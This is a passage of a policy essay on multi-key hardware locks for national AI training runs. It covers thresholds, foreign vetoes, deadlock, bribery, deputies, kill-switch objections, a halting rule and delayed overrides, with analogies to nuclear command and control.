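Suppose a training run needs signatures from four of five keyholders. The domestic keyholders are the chair of the safety board, the project's chief scientist and an officer of the chip company. Agencies in two allied countries hold the other two keys. After a bad test result, all five refuse to renew the licence.

The president dismisses the chair, then orders the scientist and the company officer to sign, and both obey. The foreign agencies do not answer, which has the same effect as a refusal because the licence expires. The table shows how many signatures the president has at each stage, depending on what happens to the chair's key.

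| Stage | The key passes to a compliant successor | The chair keeps the key and still refuses |
|---|---|---|
| After the dismissal | 1 | 0 |
| After the two orders | 3 | 2 |
| If one foreign agency gives in | 4, and the run restarts | 3, and the run stays off |
| If both foreign agencies give in | 5 | 4, and the run restarts |

In both cases, the president lacks enough keys as long as both foreign agencies refuse. The chair's key matters once one of them gives in. Suppose each agency would eventually give in with probability 0.3, independently of the other. If a successor has the chair's key, the president needs only one agency and succeeds with probability 0.51. If the chair has kept it, the president needs both, and the probability falls to 0.09. Letting dismissed holders keep their keys could therefore be as valuable as adding another ally.

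The two agencies may not be independent. If both countries rely on the same American security guarantee and would give in together, the probability is 0.3 whatever happens to the chair's key. A better choice would be countries that depend on the United States for different things, or one that hardly depends on it.

The threshold also has to suit the mix of domestic and foreign holders. If only three signatures were required instead of four, a president who controlled all the domestic keys would not need the foreign ones. Changing the list of holders would have to require all five signatures. Otherwise, the president and one compliant ally could remove the other ally.

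### Would a government accept a foreign veto?

The strongest objection is that no state racing for military advantage would let its most important project depend on another country's consent. American presidents accepted dual keys on some missiles in Britain and Canada, but never on the whole arsenal.

The Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic also suggests that it is unlikely to welcome conditions from a foreign ministry. The department would not tolerate them from an American supplier that objected to only two uses, and the appeals court accepted its worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. MeriTalk reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the ruling because no private company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

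A government that had agreed to a foreign veto could still withdraw. A president might say that an emergency had ended the agreement, then move the work to unlocked chips at home. If the government had 100,000 of these chips and a readable copy of the weights, its allies could do little except complain and withhold future supplies.

A government loses more by leaving if its partners contribute more than signatures. Suppose half of the project's 100,000 chips are in an allied country, and the weights are encrypted so that only the joint project's machines can read them. A president who walks out on day 25 of a 29-day run, and manages to unlock the half at home, has 50,000 chips and no usable weights. Restarting the run on those chips would take about 58 days, whereas the joint run had four days left. This works only if the government has no other large cluster, and the ally might withhold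 its half of the machines to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

The reply is strongest during a race that a government thinks it can win. Petrie and colleagues observe that major states are reluctant to restrict themselves without credible assurance that competitors will do the same. A government might therefore accept a foreign veto if its rival accepted one too. Allies could also demand keys at the start, in return for chips, money or sites the project needed. Belfield warns that building such institutions may take years or decades, so an agreement probably has to come well before the dispute it is meant to settle.

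A workable agreement would also have to let members leave, since few governments would sign one that did not. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal but has no physical means of enforcing it. Locked chips could enforce a notice period. After a government announced its withdrawal, its chips would keep requiring the foreign signatures for three months and then run without them. The president would still regain sole control of the chips, but only after a public announcement and a delay long enough for Congress to hold hearings.

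## Deadlock, emergencies and misuse of the veto

If keyholders can stop a training run that the head of government wants, they can also stop one that is safe and urgently needed. Nuclear planners face a similar problem, which they call the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off otherwise.

The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that measures that help with one half of the dilemma can compromise the other (Feaver 2017, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*). If junior commanders have permission to fire, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the leaders, but someone is more likely to fire without good reason. Locks reduce that danger but might leave the weapons useless in a war.

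This was why parts of the American military resisted permissive action links. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told a secret hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) in September 1962 that he accepted locks on weapons that foreign troops might seize. But he feared that a hastily introduced device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect", with weapons that would not work because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters or cut communications. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, said that one base the committee inspected had relied on commercial telephone lines to reach its commander in Paris.

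The "always" requirement is weaker for a training run than for nuclear weapons. A president who expects incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond, but a training run takes weeks and can resume from its saved weights, so a keyholder who is out of reach for a day delays the project by a day.

Feaver also describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions by senior commanders give subordinates more reason to find workarounds, which the commanders may not know about. He warns that workarounds could undo radical hardware fixes. A compute veto with no provision for emergencies would similarly give the executive a defensible reason to prepare a workaround.

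### Keyholders who are dead, unreachable or bribed

With a fail-closed lock, silence has the same effect as refusal. In a 4-of-5 scheme, two missing keyholders stop the run. This would happen for about 2% of requests if each keyholder were available 95% of the time.

Bribery is also more likely to succeed in blocking a run than in getting one approved. Suppose an outsider has a 5% chance of corrupting each keyholder, independently. The outsider then has a 2.3% chance of getting the two refusals that block a run, but only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of getting the four signatures that approve one. This imbalance is sensible if a wrong approval would do far more harm than a wrong refusal.

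Spare keyholders would mostly solve the problem of absence. However, giving two more people full keys would turn 4-of-5 into 4-of-7, and blocking a run would then take four refusals instead of two. If each keyholder independently yielded to pressure with probability 0.5, the executive's chance of getting four approvals would rise from 0.19 to 0.50.

Giving each keyholder a deputy who may sign only when that keyholder is absent would work better. If the deputies are also available 95% of the time, an approval the keyholders want to give goes through more than 99.9% of the time. The executive's chance stays at 0.19 as long as a deputy cannot overrule a refusal. If the executive could ask the deputy after a keyholder refused, that chance would rise to 0.63.

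The executive might therefore try to make keyholders absent, for example by arresting them. The chips cannot detect whether a keyholder is dead, in prison or refusing, because in each case no signature arrives. A keyholder could send the chips a signed refusal, but the executive's staff could discard it. Deputies should therefore receive refusals directly, on their own equipment, and sign only after other keyholders confirm an absence. If keyholders choose their own deputies, the executive gains less by arresting a keyholder who refuses to sign.

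### Attacks by a rival state

A rival might attack the keyholders to halt the project. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) discusses the same worry about shared control of nuclear weapons, where an enemy might think it could "game" the system by eliminating one of the people who must agree.

The Soviet Union had this problem in the Cold War, according to the political scientist Brendan Green in *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, published by War on the Rocks. In 1977 the CIA learned that several Soviet leaders had to authorise a nuclear launch together. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told Carter that the leaders, probably three of them, might struggle to launch in time unless they were constantly in touch, with "no separate vacations". The Soviet Union had to buy extra weapons and warning systems to offset the risk of losing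 its leaders. The discovery also contributed to a more aggressive American nuclear posture.

A rival would gain much less by attacking the keyholders of a training run. Killing the Soviet leaders might have prevented retaliation, whereas killing two keyholders would only delay a run until their deputies took over. Jamming the keyholders' communications would achieve even less, because a courier can carry a licence on a memory stick. Blackmail is a more serious threat because it could continue for months without anyone noticing.

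Wellerstein suggests that shared nuclear control could "degrade" to one person's control in circumstances fixed in advance, so that an enemy would gain little by killing the others. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system had a similar purpose. It would transfer launch authority to an official in a bunker if it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had no link to the leadership.

On a national AI project, the executive could easily abuse such a provision. Its staff could fake an attack on a data centre's sensors by cutting a cable, and if the provision depended on a declared emergency, the president could declare one. Kennedy's locks had a similar exception, since the memorandum attached to the White House order allowed for releasing the codes to the field "if circumstances demand".

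Early in a crisis is a bad time to relax control. In an essay on nuclear command, Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability if, early in a crisis, they give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons. An executive is also likely to be most tempted by an unsafe training run during a crisis. After an attack on the keyholders, the surviving keyholders should therefore decide when the deputies take over, and the chips should still require four signatures.

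### Favours in return for consent

A keyholder might refuse to approve a safe run to get something in return, which economists call hold-up. A legislator might want a factory in their district, a company officer might want a contract, and an ally might want lower tariffs. Delay is expensive enough to make such demands worth considering. A cluster that costs $3 billion and lasts four years loses about $2 million in value each day it is idle, and a government in a race would pay much more than that to save a day.

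Any keyholder in a 5-of-5 scheme can extort concessions alone by refusing to sign, but in a 4-of-5 scheme it takes two, and either could expose the other. Written reasons for each refusal would also help, because a demand for a contract is hard to disguise as a concern about test results. Setting conditions is not wrong in itself, and a keyholder who offers to sign after two more weeks of testing is doing the job properly. However, the prosecutors who would bring extortion charges work for the executive, so an honest objector might be accused too.

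Putting an expiry date on refusals would limit the concessions a keyholder could extract. For example, a refusal could lapse after 90 days unless the keyholders renewed it. But if the chips could then start without a licence, the executive could wait for the refusal to lapse, or detain enough keyholders to prevent its renewal. It would be safer to send the request to a second panel of keyholders when a refusal expires, and keep the chips off until that panel signs.

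The law that created the veto could also have an expiry date. Sastry and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing which computing technologies are controlled. But if the arrangement lapsed without a new law, an American president could end it by vetoing the renewal, unless two-thirds of each chamber of Congress voted to override. A compulsory review that leaves the existing rules in force would avoid this problem.

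### Unelected keyholders and an elected government

Green argues that the president has the best democratic claim to decide questions of national survival, because no other official in the nuclear chain of command would have won a nationwide election. Appointed officials and judges have a weaker mandate and military officers have none. On this view, neither a safety board nor a company officer should be able to overrule the president.

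Wellerstein replies that a rule requiring two civilians to agree would still be civilian control. He quotes the scholar Paul Bracken, who wrote that nuclear weapons "belong to the state, not to the individual in office". An elected legislature could create the keyholders by statute and let them refuse a training run, but not order one or decide how the government used a finished model.

In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair takes a position between these two. He thinks it very important that nuclear decisions stay with the president rather than the military, but he also wants major changes to restrain a president who would start a nuclear war without apparent cause.

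Green rightly notes that analysts showed little interest in sharing nuclear authority under President Obama and a great deal under President Trump, so a change would look partisan. Congress could reduce this problem by passing the law for a compute veto early, before either party knows whose president it will restrain, and having it take effect after the next presidential election.

Green also argues that legal requirements are unlikely to stop a determined president in a war or crisis. Although he opposes shared control, he writes that only several people with effective vetoes could stop one. His example is Eisenhower, who privately told members of Congress that he would act without them in a real emergency. Eisenhower also got around a law against sharing custody of nuclear weapons with allies by keeping what he called "titular possession only".

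### The case against kill switches

Chip makers and foreign buyers object to a related device, a switch for disabling chips remotely. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's executives over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked. Nvidia responded with a blog post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches in chips would create single points of failure and be "a gift to hackers". Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres. The company cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the American government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access made users less confident in the system's security. Nvidia compares a kill switch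 to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

Nvidia had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers, but its security argument is serious. A licence lock avoids part of the problem because there is no remote "off" command for a hacker to steal, the buyer knows about the lock, and no single keyholder controls it. However, a hacker could still stop the chips by blocking the delivery of licences, and a design flaw might affect all of them. Locks should therefore go only into chips for large-scale AI training. Sastry and colleagues similarly recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing out of compute governance.

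The parking-brake comparison is harder to answer. Nvidia accepts features such as remote wipe on a phone because the user controls them. It now requires location checks of some foreign cloud companies, but those companies run the checks themselves and use them to prepare for government audits. A technical veto has to be outside the user's control or it would not restrain the user. The best defence is that the owner agreed to it. A government that buys locked chips because its own legislature required them has agreed to the lock, unlike a hospital whose scanner contains a secret switch.

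Other countries object on grounds of sovereignty, which Ansari lists among the main threats to compute governance. In *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column from November 2026, Sharma imagines a foreign chip maker having to switch off an active defence system because of export rules. Sharma knows of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel has admitted remotely disabling chips over an export violation, but fear of this could change what countries buy. Derek Bambauer, a law professor, told USA Today that the proposed American kill-switch law might make foreign AI products more attractive.

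A government could avoid most of this by locking only the chips in its own project, but the executive could then use unlocked chips elsewhere. Locking every large cluster would prevent that but worsen the sovereignty problem, because private companies and foreign customers would also depend on the keyholders. The US government would have the same worry about keys held abroad.

### When a halt is worth its cost

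A simple rule shows what a board and a president might be disagreeing about. Let p be the probability that a run ends in catastrophe, C the loss if it does, and D the loss from halting a run that would have been safe. The expected loss from continuing is pC. If a halt always prevents the catastrophe, and stopping a dangerous run costs nothing, the expected loss from halting is (1 − p)D. Halting is therefore right when:

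pC > (1 − p)D

This is the same as p > D/(C + D). The table uses arbitrary units of loss.

| Judgement | p | C | D | Expected loss from continuing | Expected loss from halting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 5% | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 9.5 | Halt |
| President who thinks the danger is remote | 0.2% | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 9.98 | Continue |
| President who fears losing the race | 5% | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 475 | Continue |

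All three judgements use the same rule and the same value for C. The first president disagrees with the board about p, and the second disagrees about D. If D is 10, halting is right once p exceeds about 1%, but if D is 500, p has to exceed 33%. The board may know more about the model and the president more about the rival, so neither clearly judges both numbers better. D could also include the loss of a defensive tool, since Bambauer points out that AI can help find and fix the software flaws that attackers exploit.

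The result also depends on how much of each loss the decision-maker bears. Michael Vermeer of RAND told USA Today that people who are not liable for failing to use a kill switch might never have a rational reason to use it. If a company's managers bore all of D but only 1% of C, then with the board's values for C and D they would halt a run only if p exceeded 50%. Keyholders could have the opposite bias. If they bore all the blame for a catastrophe but only 1% of the loss from a wrong halt, they would refuse whenever p exceeded 0.01%. A scheme that protects keyholders from punishment for refusing therefore needs another way to make them take the loss from a halt seriously, such as requiring them to publish their reasons later.

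The rule favours halting too much if someone else would create the same danger anyway. If a rival were training a similar model, so that a halt would remove only a tenth of the expected loss from catastrophe, the board should halt only if p exceeded about 9%, rather than 1%.

### Smaller stops

Narrowing the veto is one way to reduce D. A scheme could require only two signatures for small runs, so that absences rarely delayed ordinary research. The executive could exploit this exception unless the chips kept a cumulative count of operations across runs and the size limit fell as training methods improved.

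A refusal could also limit computing instead of stopping it. Suppose the keyholders refuse when the 29-day run is 60% complete, and the chips slow to 10% of their normal speed. The executive could finish the run in about four more months, which might be quicker than breaking the lock. At 1% of normal speed, it would take more than three years.

Even 1% might be too much for reinforcement learning, which needs much less compute. At that limit, the 100,000-chip cluster would still do 10^23 FLOP in about three days. If the chips have sealed processors that track where weights came from, the keyholders could block all further training of the disputed model and let unrelated work continue. With simpler locks, they would have to choose between stopping all work on the cluster and setting a limit that the executive might exploit.

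### An override that takes time

A delayed override would let the president start a training run without the keyholders' approval, but only after a fixed wait. The chips would begin a countdown when they received a signed override request and would allow the run when it ended. This would give an elected government the final say and prevent dead, bribed or greedy keyholders from blocking the project forever.

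Feaver thinks the best nuclear reforms would give a president more time to make a considered decision, with advice from leaders in Congress if possible. A delayed override would likewise give more time for a decision about a training run. During the delay, Congress could hold hearings or cut off funding, a court could issue an order, and engineers could run more tests.

An executive might start the countdown before any dispute arose, so that the override would be ready when needed. To prevent this, each request should apply to one run that the keyholders have already refused, and should expire if the president does not use it. The chips would also need a clock that the executive's staff could not change.

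It should also be impossible to start the countdown in secret. Computers at several independent institutions could automatically publish and then sign any override request, and the chips could require signatures from most of them before starting the countdown. The institutions would not judge requests, since that would give them a second veto. A fault or an attack could still prevent some of them from signing, so the scheme would need enough institutions to reach a majority without those.

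A 30-day wait before the official override could be enough for an urgent court order but not for a full ruling, since a preliminary injunction took 17 days in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A new 29-day training run started after that wait would finish on day 59, about as soon as the executive could finish it on existing unlocked chips under the earlier estimates. With a 90-day wait, the unlocked chips would be faster, so the executive would have little reason to use the override. Extending the wait would therefore help only if the faster ways around the lock were closed first.
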